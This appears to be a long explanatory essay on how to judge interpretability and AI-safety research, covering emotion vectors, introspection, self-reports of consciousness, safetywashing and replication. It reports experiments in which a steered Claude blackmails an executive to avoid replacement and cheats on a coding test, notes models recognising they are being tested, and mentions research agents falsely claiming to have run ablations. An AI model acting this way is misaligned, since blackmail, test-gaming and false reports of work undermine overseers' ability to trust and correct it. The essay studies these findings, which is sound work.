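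A failure in another model doesn't necessarily refute the original result, because the second model may be unable to do the task. GPT-2, for example, can't answer the weekday questions, so it is a poor test of whether models use a ring to answer them. If the second model can do the task and the finding still fails there, the finding may remain true of the first model, but the paper's title and abstract should name the first model instead of referring to language models in general.

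## What can geometry show about consciousness or inner states?

Suppose the calmness direction has passed every check so far. Random data and word counts don't reproduce it, pushing activations along it changes the replies, and it appears in models from several developers. A paper could still make the mistake of inferring "the model is calm" from "the model separates calm texts from agitated ones", and then inferring "the model feels calm".

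A probe with good baselines can show that a model distinguishes calm texts from others. To show that the model itself is calm, a team needs evidence that the activations describe the model rather than the people in the text, and that they affect its behaviour roughly as calm would. A novelist, for example, can track a character's panic without panicking. To show that the model feels calm, the team also needs a well-supported theory of which processes produce experience.

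### Why a model would represent feelings anyway

Language models learn to predict human writing, and people write differently depending on how they feel. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) gives the example of a frustrated customer, who phrases a reply differently from a satisfied one. A model that tracks the customer's frustration will predict the reply better.

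We should therefore expect a good model to separate calm texts from agitated ones whether or not it feels anything. Bayes' rule shows what this does to the evidence:

$$\frac{P(\text{feels}\mid\text{finding})}{P(\text{doesn't}\mid\text{finding})} = \frac{P(\text{finding}\mid\text{feels})}{P(\text{finding}\mid\text{doesn't})}\times\frac{P(\text{feels})}{P(\text{doesn't})}$$

If the finding has a 99% chance of turning up either way, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. The same reasoning applies to a "consciousness spectrum" like Zhao's, since people also write about meditation differently than they write about dreamless sleep.

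Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic ran PCA on 171 emotion vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's chat models. The first component ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions and correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness. Another component tracked intensity, with a correlation of 0.66. The researchers don't find this surprising, and expect that a simple embedding model might produce a similar map.

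### Emotion vectors that change behaviour

The more informative part of the study is its causal tests. To get the vectors, the researchers had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, with instructions never to use the emotion's name or a direct synonym. If $\bar h_e$ is the average activation over the stories about emotion $e$, the vector is

$$v_e = (I - P)\Big(\bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'}\bar h_{e'}\Big)$$

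where $P$ picks out the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral dialogues, so that $I - P$ removes them.

Banning the emotion words was a good precaution. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) objected that studies of "emotion circuits" had used texts with explicit emotion words, so the circuits might only detect words like "devastated". In one of Sofroniew's tests, a user writes that they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. Changing only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 mg, raised the reading on the "terrified" vector in the later layers, so emotional vocabulary can't explain the increase.

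The researchers then steered the model by adding or subtracting a vector 5% as long as a typical activation. In one test, Claude plays an AI assistant that is about to be replaced and learns that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, it has to write code to meet a speed requirement that can't be met without cheating.

| Steering | Blackmails the executive | Cheats on the coding test |
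|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |

Pushes of the same size had opposite effects, so general damage from steering can't explain these results. Steering toward "happy" and toward "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the explanation isn't simply that bad moods lead to bad behaviour. The researchers used an earlier version of the model for the blackmail test because the final one too often recognised that it was in a test. In the coding test, the model steered toward desperation cheated without showing any clear sign of emotion to someone reading the transcript.

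This is good evidence that Claude uses its emotion vectors. It is weaker evidence that Claude has emotions of its own, because the same vectors respond to the feelings of users and fictional characters. The researchers found separate directions for the current speaker and the other speaker, but these stayed much the same when they replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2".

The vectors also track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a joke. The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state by training a probe on dialogues in which characters hide their feelings or talk about something else. The probe picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated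 it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

A transformer could have a lasting emotional state without keeping the emotion continuously active, because it can look up earlier parts of a conversation whenever it needs them. Sofroniew and colleagues call what they found "functional emotions", meaning human-like patterns of behaviour driven by emotion representations, and say that these don't imply any experience.

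Outsiders can't repeat the steering on Claude because its weights are private. Two studies of other models support some of the findings, but neither replicates the blackmail result. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, by Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, locates emotion representations in specific regions of models from several families. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* (2026) studies the components behind emotional expression using input texts without emotion words.

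### Can a model detect a planted thought?

Another way to study inner states is to ask the model about them. But its training text is full of people describing their own minds, so a fluent answer proves little. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) got around this by changing the model's internal state and checking whether its report changed too.

He computed a vector for a word such as "bread" by taking the model's activation after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activation for other words. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations, added the vector, and asked whether it noticed one. He counted an answer as a success only if the model claimed to detect a thought before naming the concept, and then named it correctly. The claim had to come first because a model that had already written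 about bread could have inferred the injection from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. With no injection, the released Claude models never falsely claimed to detect one in 100 trials, which puts the true rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. The injections didn't make the model say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. Random vectors worked less well, with 9 detections in 100 trials even at a much greater strength.

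Lindsey requires a report to be accurate, to depend on the internal state, and not to come from reading earlier output. He also requires the model to represent that it has the thought, not just turn an urge to say "bread" into words. He says he has only indirect evidence for this last condition.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts, and found the same basic effect. Without an injection, neither model claimed to detect one (30 trials for Qwen, 50 for Llama). With an injection, Qwen detected it in up to 54% of its coherent answers, depending on the layer, and Llama in up to 32%.

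But the models were much worse at identifying the thought. Neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer, and 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". When the researchers stopped the injection just before the model began its answer, detection hardly changed, but mentions of the right concept fell sharply at the later layers. So the models seem to detect that something is odd and then guess what it is. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to the theory that people often make up explanations for their own behaviour.

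The extra controls are a reason for caution about models' reports of experience. At one setting, Qwen answered 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It also agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it reported an injection in *another* model as often as in itself, which suggests a bias toward answering yes. The detection rate was clearly higher than the rates on these controls only at some layers.

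Macar and Yang, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), also found detection without false positives in open models. The ability was absent before the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Removing directions linked to refusal improved detection by about 50%, so the models' tendency to decline such questions may hide some of the ability. Lindsey advised this project, so Lederman and Mahowald's replication is more independent.

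These experiments show that some reports depend on internal states. They don't support the details of a model's description of its inner life, which are usually what a preprint about consciousness would quote.

### When models say they have experiences

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, told seven chat models to "focus on any focus itself" and to keep feeding their output back into their input. They then asked what the direct subjective experience was, "if anything". Between 66% and 100% of the answers described an experience, depending on the model. Six of the models almost never described one after prompts to write about Roman history or about consciousness as an idea, or with no prompt beforehand. The seventh, Claude 4 Opus, described an experience every time even with no prompt beforehand.

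The comparison is flawed because the focusing prompt also included an instruction to avoid "abstract, third-person explanations", and the control prompts did not. That instruction may discourage the standard reply that an AI has no experiences.

To test whether the models were playing a role, Berg and colleagues adjusted sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.3 70B with labels such as "acts of deception and dishonesty". The model said it was conscious in 96% of trials when they suppressed these features and in 16% when they amplified them. Suppressing the features also made the model's answers more truthful on a test of common misconceptions. Berg and colleagues suggest that, taken at face value, these results mean the model may be playing a role when it denies being conscious. They found no such effect after the control prompts, which counts against the explanation that suppression simply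 makes the model more likely to say yes.

Another possible explanation requires neither experience nor deception. A model may be continuing the kind of self-description it learned from people, without representing this as a performance. Deception features would then not show that anything was wrong. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues for this explanation.

The geometric evidence is the weakest part of the paper. The researchers asked each model for five adjectives describing its current state and turned the answers into vectors with a separate embedding model. The average cosine similarity was 0.657 after the focusing prompt and 0.628 after the history prompt, with a reported p-value of $1.4\times10^{-55}$. The p-value was calculated as if the 9,591 pairs were independent, but they come from only 139 answers ($139 \times 138 / 2 = 9{,}591$). The vectors also show only that the answers have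 similar meanings, not that the seven models were in similar internal states. Models that have just read the same instructions about focus might well choose words like "focused".

Later studies make self-reports look even less reliable as evidence. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) tested 115 models and found that those from Meta, Mistral and Google almost never denied being conscious, while those from Alibaba and Allen AI did so 80–95% of the time. Yet Google's models described no experience in any of Berg's control trials, so the wording of the question must matter too. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) found that several open models deny being sentient, and that truth probes gave no sign that these denials were untruthful. However, the study didn't repeat Berg's experiment, and truth probes have the problems described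 earlier with new kinds of lies.

### A workspace inside Claude

Other researchers start from a theory of consciousness instead of the model's self-reports. Global workspace theory describes the brain as many specialised processes working in parallel. In this theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace of limited capacity that all the other processes can read.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude, using five properties from research on conscious access: a person can report the information, control it, reason with it and apply it flexibly, and only a small part of what the brain processes is available in these ways.

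They began with the ability to report. For each layer $\ell$, they measured how a small change to an activation affects the final layer, at the same token or later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then by the output vectors $u(y)$ gives each word a score for how strongly the activation tends to make the model say it, now or later. Each word therefore has its own direction in every layer. The "J-space" contains combinations of a few of these directions, typically up to 25. It accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in activations.

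In one test, the model has to think of a sport and then name it. Replacing the "soccer" direction with the "rugby" direction before it answered changed its answer from soccer to rugby. The researchers then split their vectors for such concepts into the part inside the J-space and the rest, and scaled both to the same length. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest.

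This result is less striking than it looks, because the researchers chose the J-space directions for their effect on words. The other properties are a better test because the method builds them in less directly. When the model had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" was the top word in several layers, although its output didn't mention fruit. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly at more complex reasoning.

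Gurnee and colleagues also list ways Claude differs from the theory's picture of the brain. Claude has no clearly separate processes competing for entry to the workspace, and it broadcasts information in a single pass through its layers instead of through feedback loops. They don't know whether anything in Claude corresponds to "ignition", the sudden burst of activity with which information enters the brain's workspace. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

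Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the brain theory, questioned the team during the work. In their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say the report changed partly in response to their queries. Criticism from people who know what the theory requires is a good sign in work like this, and most preprints don't have it.

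### Integrated information

Integrated information theory is harder to apply to activations. It equates consciousness with Φ, a measure of the extent to which a system's physical causes and effects can't be divided into independent parts. A system whose signals travel strictly one way has a Φ of zero, however rich its activations are. Φ also depends on the hardware, so running the same model on a different kind of chip could change it.

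A preprint that calculates "integration" from activations may be measuring statistical dependence instead. Suppose two numbers in a network, $A$ and $B$, both copy the same coin toss. Their mutual information, which measures how much one reveals about the other, is

$$I(A;B) = 2\times\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1/2}{1/2\times 1/2} = 1 \text{ bit}$$

This is the most information two binary numbers can share, yet neither affects the other. We can't infer anything about Φ from a high score of this kind.

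### Can internal evidence bear on experience?

Berg and colleagues think geometry can show something about consciousness. They cite a survey in which Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and others turn theories of consciousness into lists of properties to look for in AI systems. They say the strongest support for a model's reports of experience would come from activations showing that self-reference produces the processes these theories describe. On this view, researchers can learn something from a model's internals if they first use a theory to predict what they should find.

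The opposing argument is that the theories disagree, and nothing inside a language model can tell us which is right:

| Theory | What it requires | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Many processes read the same information, and feedback loops keep it active | The J-space resembles a workspace, but works without such loops |
| Recurrent processing | Feedback turns an unconscious one-way sweep into conscious perception | The computation for each token runs one way, though the model rereads its own output |
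| Higher-order thought | The system has a thought about its own state | Models can detect injected thoughts but often misidentify them |
| Integrated information | Physical causes and effects can't be split into independent parts | Activations alone can't settle it |

*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) makes continual learning a requirement for consciousness, which would rule out any model whose weights stay fixed after training. Researchers can check a theory of human consciousness against what volunteers say they experienced. That check is much weaker for a model that learned to talk about experience from human writing.

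Some arithmetic shows how far each side is right. The probability that a model is conscious, given evidence $E$, is a sum over theories $T$:

$$P(\text{conscious}\mid E) = \sum_T P(T)\,P(\text{conscious}\mid T, E)$$

If you give workspace theory a 30% chance of being true, and an experiment raises your estimate that a model meets the theory's requirements from 20% to 80%, the theory's contribution to your overall probability that the model is conscious rises from 6% to 24%. Even a perfect result couldn't raise that contribution above 30%. For someone who gives the theory a 2% chance, the same experiment would raise it from 0.4% to 1.6%.

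So internal evidence can change a reasonable person's mind, but how much depends heavily on the theory they started with. The calculation also assumes that the requirements stay fixed. If a team drops feedback loops from the list after finding that the model has none, the 80% estimate no longer means much.

### Questions for a paper about inner states

1. Does any experiment go beyond showing that the model separates texts about the state?
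2. Would a model that only predicts human writing well, and feels nothing, give the same result?
3. Does the direction respond differently to the model's own situation than to the feelings of a user or a fictional character?
4. When researchers push activations along the direction, does behaviour change as the state would predict, and do pushes of equal size in other directions have different effects?
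5. If the evidence is what the model says about itself, did the researchers change an internal state and check that the report changed with it? Did they also ask absurd questions, such as whether the model can feel its hands?
6. Do the reports survive a change of wording and a change of developer?
7. Which theory of consciousness links the result to experience, and does the paper measure what that theory is about?
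8. Did the team say beforehand which result would have counted against its conclusion?

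## Does an alignment framing make a result more or less credible?

A paper about the calmness direction might open with the dangers of advanced AI and close by calling its finding a new route to alignment. This framing has no bearing on whether the direction exists. It adds the claim that the direction could help make AI safer, and that claim needs separate evidence.

The added safety claim is also less likely to be true than the claim that the direction is real. Suppose a reader gives the direction a 90% chance of being real and, if it is real, a 10% chance of being useful for safety. The chance that it is both is 9%. Someone who reads the paper because its last sentence mentions safety is interested in the 9% claim, but most of the experiments test whether the direction is real.

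### What the word can bring

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways ordinary research can acquire a safety label. People tend to count work from a safety team or a famous safety researcher as safety work by default. Companies like to report progress on safety when the public or regulators are watching. Grant applicants have a reason to describe their work in the funder's terms. The word "alignment" can also attract readers, help a paper get into a workshop and help its author get a job. The paper gives no figures for how often any of this happens.

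These incentives are a reason to check whether the result supports the safety claim, but they aren't evidence of bad faith, since a researcher can care about alignment and still misjudge how much a result helps with it.

A popular topic also produces more false results, even if nobody exaggerates. If 20 teams look for a deception direction, and each has a 5% chance of finding a convincing one by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will. Concepts that fewer teams study produce fewer of these lucky results. Approval from specialists is only a partial safeguard, since the paper on hierarchical concepts won its prize before the team had added shuffled controls.

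### When a safety score measures ability

Ren and colleagues asked whether models score better on safety tests simply because they are more capable. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress on safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They put these in a table $B$ with a row for each model and a column for each test, and scaled every column to mean 0 and variance 1. PCA then gave the direction $v$ along which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. The capability score of model $i$ is its position along that direction:

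$$c_i = \sum_j B_{ij}\,v_j$$

For each safety test, they ranked the models by safety and by capability and computed Spearman's correlation. Without ties, this is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where $m$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. If five models come in the same order on both lists except that the top two swap places, $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$.

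The ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so a safety test with a similar figure measures little that is new. Ren and colleagues treated values below 0.4 as low. In this table, a higher score on a test always means a safer model:

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long texts; researchers use it to study how people could supervise AI | 0.89 |
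| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safety training | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not giving the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
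| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −0.88 |

By one count, scores on around half of the safety tests rose largely with general capability. A developer could raise its score on ETHICS, one of these tests, just by training a larger model. But more capable models were more sycophantic and knew more about biological weapons, so progress on tests of those two problems can't be a by-product of general capability.

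Sometimes the problem is in the formula. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. A common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the model's confidence $c$ and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If $a(c)$ is the share of correct answers at confidence $c$, then

$$\text{Brier} = \mathbb{E}\big[(a(c) - c)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[a(c)(1-a(c))\big]$$

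Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. Suppose one model is always 90% sure and is right 90% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.09 = 0.09. Another is always 100% sure and is right 92% of the time, so it scores 0.0064 + 0.0736 = 0.08. Lower is better, so the overconfident model gets the better score because it is more accurate. Across the chat models, results on the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. For a measure based on the first part alone, the correlation was 0.20.

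Even if the study's 26 models were independent, a measured correlation of 0.4 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.7, and the models are not fully independent because they come from a handful of families. A high correlation can also reflect a tiny effect. If safety scores rise in perfect order of capability, but only from 70.0 to 70.5, the correlation is 1 even though more capability hardly helps. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, an online discussion of the paper, one of the study's researchers agrees that tests of this kind are less open to safetywashing.

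Ren and colleagues also left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks, so their results don't show that papers about geometry are safetywashing. A reader can still use their method. Suppose a preprint reports that moral concepts form a cleaner shape in larger models. If cooking terms do too, the preprint has probably measured general ability. Claims about lie detection need the same care, because the detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested on prompted lies also worked better on more capable models. Comparing two methods on the same model avoids this problem.

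### Speculation that looks like explanation

Preprints often present a guess as a conclusion when they move from a geometric result to a claim about safety. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes this habit throughout machine learning. Its main example is batch normalization, a popular technique that makes networks easier to train. The paper that introduced the technique said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", meaning changes in the distribution of activations during training, but never specified how to measure those changes. Other researchers repeated this explanation as a well-known fact, perhaps because the technique worked so well, but some later work suggested it was wrong. Similarly, a sound geometric result can lead readers to accept a claim about alignment that the result doesn't support.

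Names can also imply claims that nobody has argued for. Lipton and Steinhardt's examples include "thought vectors" and the "consciousness prior". The name "deception direction" has the same problem, and a reader can test for it by calling the vector "direction 7" and checking whether the argument still works.

"Alignment" has several meanings. MT-Bench measures whether a model's answers are the kind people like, and Ren and colleagues count it as an alignment test. Other researchers use the word for preventing a model from deceiving its developers, and we can learn very little about deception from whether a model's answers are pleasing.

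Speculation does no harm if the authors label it. Dropout is a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The paper that introduced it contains a long speculation about sexual reproduction, but only in a section called "Motivation". A paragraph about alignment in a similar section shouldn't count against a paper.

Lipton and Steinhardt support their opinion with selected examples, some from their own papers, and say they are only speculating that these habits are becoming more common. They also accept that strict standards could keep out unusual ideas. They advise authors to ask whether they would rely on their own explanation to make a prediction or get a system to work. Readers can ask the same about the sentence that connects a geometric shape to safety.

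### Has interpretability made AI safer?

Some critics think mechanistic interpretability has little to offer safety. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, call its returns "roughly nonexistent". They argue that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp, perhaps a paragraph, must leave out unusual cases, where dangers often arise.

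They also point to interpretability's poor track record. For example, saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a network's decision, but a 2020 study found that the maps barely changed when researchers randomised some of the network's layers. A 2021 study of BERT found that a neuron's apparent meaning disappeared on a different dataset.

The track record is the stronger argument, because a tool can be useful without explaining everything. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind present some of the best evidence for the critics, but in the same report they note that an approximate picture of a model may be enough to detect deception.

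The team reasoned that if sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were going to help with ambitious safety goals, SAEs should already make something new possible. They chose to work on detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training set. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The team expected a detector built from a few SAE latents to do well on new jailbreaks, because it would have less room to learn accidental patterns.

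An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 latents, it did well on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAEs did help the researchers find and correct formatting differences between harmful and harmless prompts, such as ending in brackets.

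The DeepMind team decided to give SAE research a lower priority for now and move to other kinds of interpretability. Hendrycks and Hiscott open their essay by saying DeepMind was deprioritising mechanistic interpretability, which is broader than what the team announced. The method that performed best in the experiment was a linear probe, so the result counts against SAEs but in favour of the simplest idea in representation geometry.

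Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could also match SAEs at spotting accidental patterns and poor data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising SAE results kept disappearing once the researchers, who "really wanted SAEs to win", found a strong baseline. A negative result deserves extra weight when the people reporting it hoped for a positive one. However, Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the DeepMind report and the Kantamneni study, so the two sets of results aren't fully independent.

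In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts answers sceptics by arguing that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because people built them, and that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things. He also lists improvements that came from studying networks, including a record-setting image classifier in 2013 and better designs for language models. These improvements show that interpretability can be useful, but they are gains in capability.

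Potts concedes that he has no success story on safety yet. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt (the standing instructions a chat model receives). As far as the public knows, interpretability played no part.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In that work, simple steering was more effective than complex methods in a Claude Sonnet model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that Nanda's team at DeepMind now measures its progress on practical tasks instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole models.

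MIT researcher Stephen Casper has proposed a useful test for such cases, which is whether an interpretability method achieves anything that other tools don't. SAEs failed this test on harmful requests because a probe worked better. The case for steering against evaluation awareness is stronger, because a model that recognises when it is being tested can defeat ordinary behavioural tests.

Explaining how a network works doesn't always solve the practical problem. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper describes asking researchers to find the hidden rules he had used to label the training data of two small networks. They found the first rule. They explained how the second network worked but didn't find its rule, and Casper accepted the solution with reservations.

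The people in this dispute have interests too. Hendrycks and Hiscott end their essay by recommending representation engineering, a method Hendrycks's own group uses to find and change patterns across many neurons. A calmness direction is such a pattern, so their essay is a poor argument against one. Potts wrote for a meeting organised by Anthropic and Goodfire, which both work on interpretability. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that safety-critical industries make little use of interpretability findings because nobody can certify them, and they propose a new reviewing platform. They cite two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same network behaviour. A third paper later showed that both were partly right.

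These interests don't make anyone wrong, but they matter more for a judgement like "roughly nonexistent" than for DeepMind's comparison, which other researchers can check by running a similar test.

### Preprints written with AI

AI tools have made it much easier to produce something that looks like a research paper. The preprint server arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, twice as many as two years earlier, and submissions to its AI category grew more than sixfold, according to Avasthi (2026). The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026) reports that arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, mainly blames AI tools for the growth.

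The server has tightened its rules several times. First-time contributors need an endorsement from an established author, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. In autumn 2025, its computer science section stopped accepting review articles that had not passed peer review. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, examined the reasoning behind this rule with two methods for detecting AI-written text. Such text was more common in reviews than in other papers, but almost six times as many AI-generated papers were outside the review category, so the rule misses most of them.

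In May 2026, the server announced a one-year ban for authors who leave clear evidence that they didn't check AI output. After the ban, they can post only papers that a peer-reviewed venue has already accepted, according to the wording FlowingData (2026) reproduces. The evidence could be a reference to a paper that doesn't exist or, in an example from CERN Courier (2026), a leftover instruction from the AI to fill in the real numbers. Times Higher Education (2026) reported that research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale.

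Since October 2026, each person can submit only two papers a month, and rejected papers count toward the limit. Avasthi objects that volunteer moderators' time now limits how much science appears, even when AI has helped people do real research faster.

These rules catch carelessness and excess volume, but a paper can satisfy all of them and still have no untrained control. AI help with the writing doesn't make a result false either. But long papers full of equations used to show at least that someone had made an effort. Lipton recalls that when he was a student, an experienced colleague advised him to add more equations to a paper because they tend to impress reviewers. An AI model can now add them in seconds, so a long paper full of them no longer shows effort.

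Checking references is quick, but checking only a few can miss invented ones. If one in ten is invented, checking five at random will find a fake 41% of the time, and checking 20 will find one 88% of the time. The code is also worth checking for the key control. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on AI agents that do this kind of research, describes agents that claimed to have run ablation studies when their code showed they hadn't.

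### Deleting the alignment sentences

A reader can test the framing by deleting every sentence about alignment, safety or risk from the abstract and introduction, and checking whether the experiments still make sense. If they do, the framing was an addition, and the reader can judge the paper as a study of geometry. The experiments in the imagined calmness paper would still make sense. But the safety problem determined Cooney and colleagues' experiments. Without it, it would be hard to see why they trained 13 models to hide something and then measured how many lies their detectors missed.

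In a comment under Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay, for example, someone recommends their own paper on how a model's activations curve through space as it processes a text, and ends with a hope for "new paths to responsible alignment". Removing that phrase wouldn't change the description of the method, but that doesn't tell us whether the method works.

The next step is to ask which safety decision the result would change, such as whether a company releases a model, which of two monitors it runs, or whether it trusts a test the model has passed. The reader should be able to say what result would change that decision.

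Even a true and relevant result can leave a decision unchanged. Suppose a company will hold back a model if it thinks the chance of hidden deception is above 5%, and its current estimate is 2%. A new finding is twice as likely if the model is deceptive as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the estimate rises to 3.9%, so the company still releases the model. If the finding were three times as likely, the estimate would rise to 5.8% and the company would hold the model back. When choosing between monitors, the better one catches more dangerous replies at the same rate of false alarms, and the shape of the representation is irrelevant unless it improves that catch rate.

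Many good papers, including the early work on number rings, change no safety decision. When a paper's result would not change any such decision, a reader can set aside the safety claim and still accept the geometric finding. A paper entirely about deception needs more caution, because it can still lack the simple baseline that would explain its result.

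## How much should the replication record count?

Most readers will never run a missing baseline themselves, so they rely heavily on others to run it. Passing such a check should raise their confidence more if a false finding would rarely have passed.

### What one check is worth

Suppose that 10% of the striking claims in some area are true, and that a study of a true claim comes out positive 80% of the time. If a study of a false claim comes out positive with probability $\alpha$, Bayes' rule gives the share of positive results that are right:

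$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{positive}) = \frac{0.1\times 0.8}{0.1\times 0.8 + 0.9\,\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ the answer is 64%, and with $\alpha = 0.4$ it is 18%. All the probabilities in this example are illustrative. A false-positive rate of 0.4 is easy to reach by accident. A team that tries ten independent analyses at the usual 5% threshold and reports whichever one is significant has a rate of $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 0.40.

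Of 1,000 claims, 100 are true. Positive results came from 80 of the true claims and 360 of the 900 false ones, so 18% of the positive findings are true. If an outsider then applies a check that true findings pass 90% of the time and false ones 20%, 72 true and 72 false findings remain, and the share that are true rises to 50%.

Other checks would change the 18% by very different amounts:

| Check | True findings that pass | False findings that pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
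|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the authors' code | 95% | 90% | 19% | 10% |
| Testing the claim on new data or models | 90% | 20% | 50% | 3% |
| Testing a detailed prediction that few false theories would get right | 80% | 2% | 90% | 4% |

Rerunning a paper's code adds little evidence because whatever produced a false result the first time is usually still in the code. Repeated tests on new data raise confidence quickly if they are independent. A second pass raises the probability that the result is true from 50% to 82%, and a third raises it to 95%. That is just above 92%, the threshold at which a team with a 26-week project would expect to save time by skipping its own 2-week replication.

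### Where to look

Lan and colleagues say that checks of existing interpretability papers are scattered across blog posts, Twitter threads, chat servers and private messages. They add that this work brings little prestige, so much of it never becomes a paper.

A useful example to trace is the fractal (a shape that repeats at smaller and smaller scales) that Shai, Marzen and colleagues reported inside small transformers in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). The paper's conference page links to OpenReview, where many machine-learning conferences post referees' reports. A forum version with the same title lists later posts that link to it, including *Towards understanding the representation of belief state*, a 2025 study of a transformer trained on the same kind of data.

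The most informative follow-up is easier to miss because its title doesn't suggest a replication. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) retrained the same kind of model from scratch. Readers can find such work by going through the papers that cite the original and searching each one for the original authors' names.

Comparing a preprint's earlier versions with the latest shows what the authors added in response to criticism, as Park's team did with its shuffled controls. Authors also sometimes correct themselves elsewhere. Redwood Research's researchers, for example, later acknowledged that parts of their write-up on adversarial training had been misleading, according to a discussion under *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a plan for a team that would replicate safety research.

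The code linked from a paper may be missing important parts. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent that reruns interpretability research and compared its verdicts with those of human experts. The agent found no scripts for the probe analysis or the test against attacks reported in one paper on erasing knowledge from language models. Another paper's code included a notebook that wouldn't open because of a missing bracket.

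The experts spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project, and often more than 3.35 hours on projects written by people. A reader with only ten minutes can still look for the script that runs the key control.

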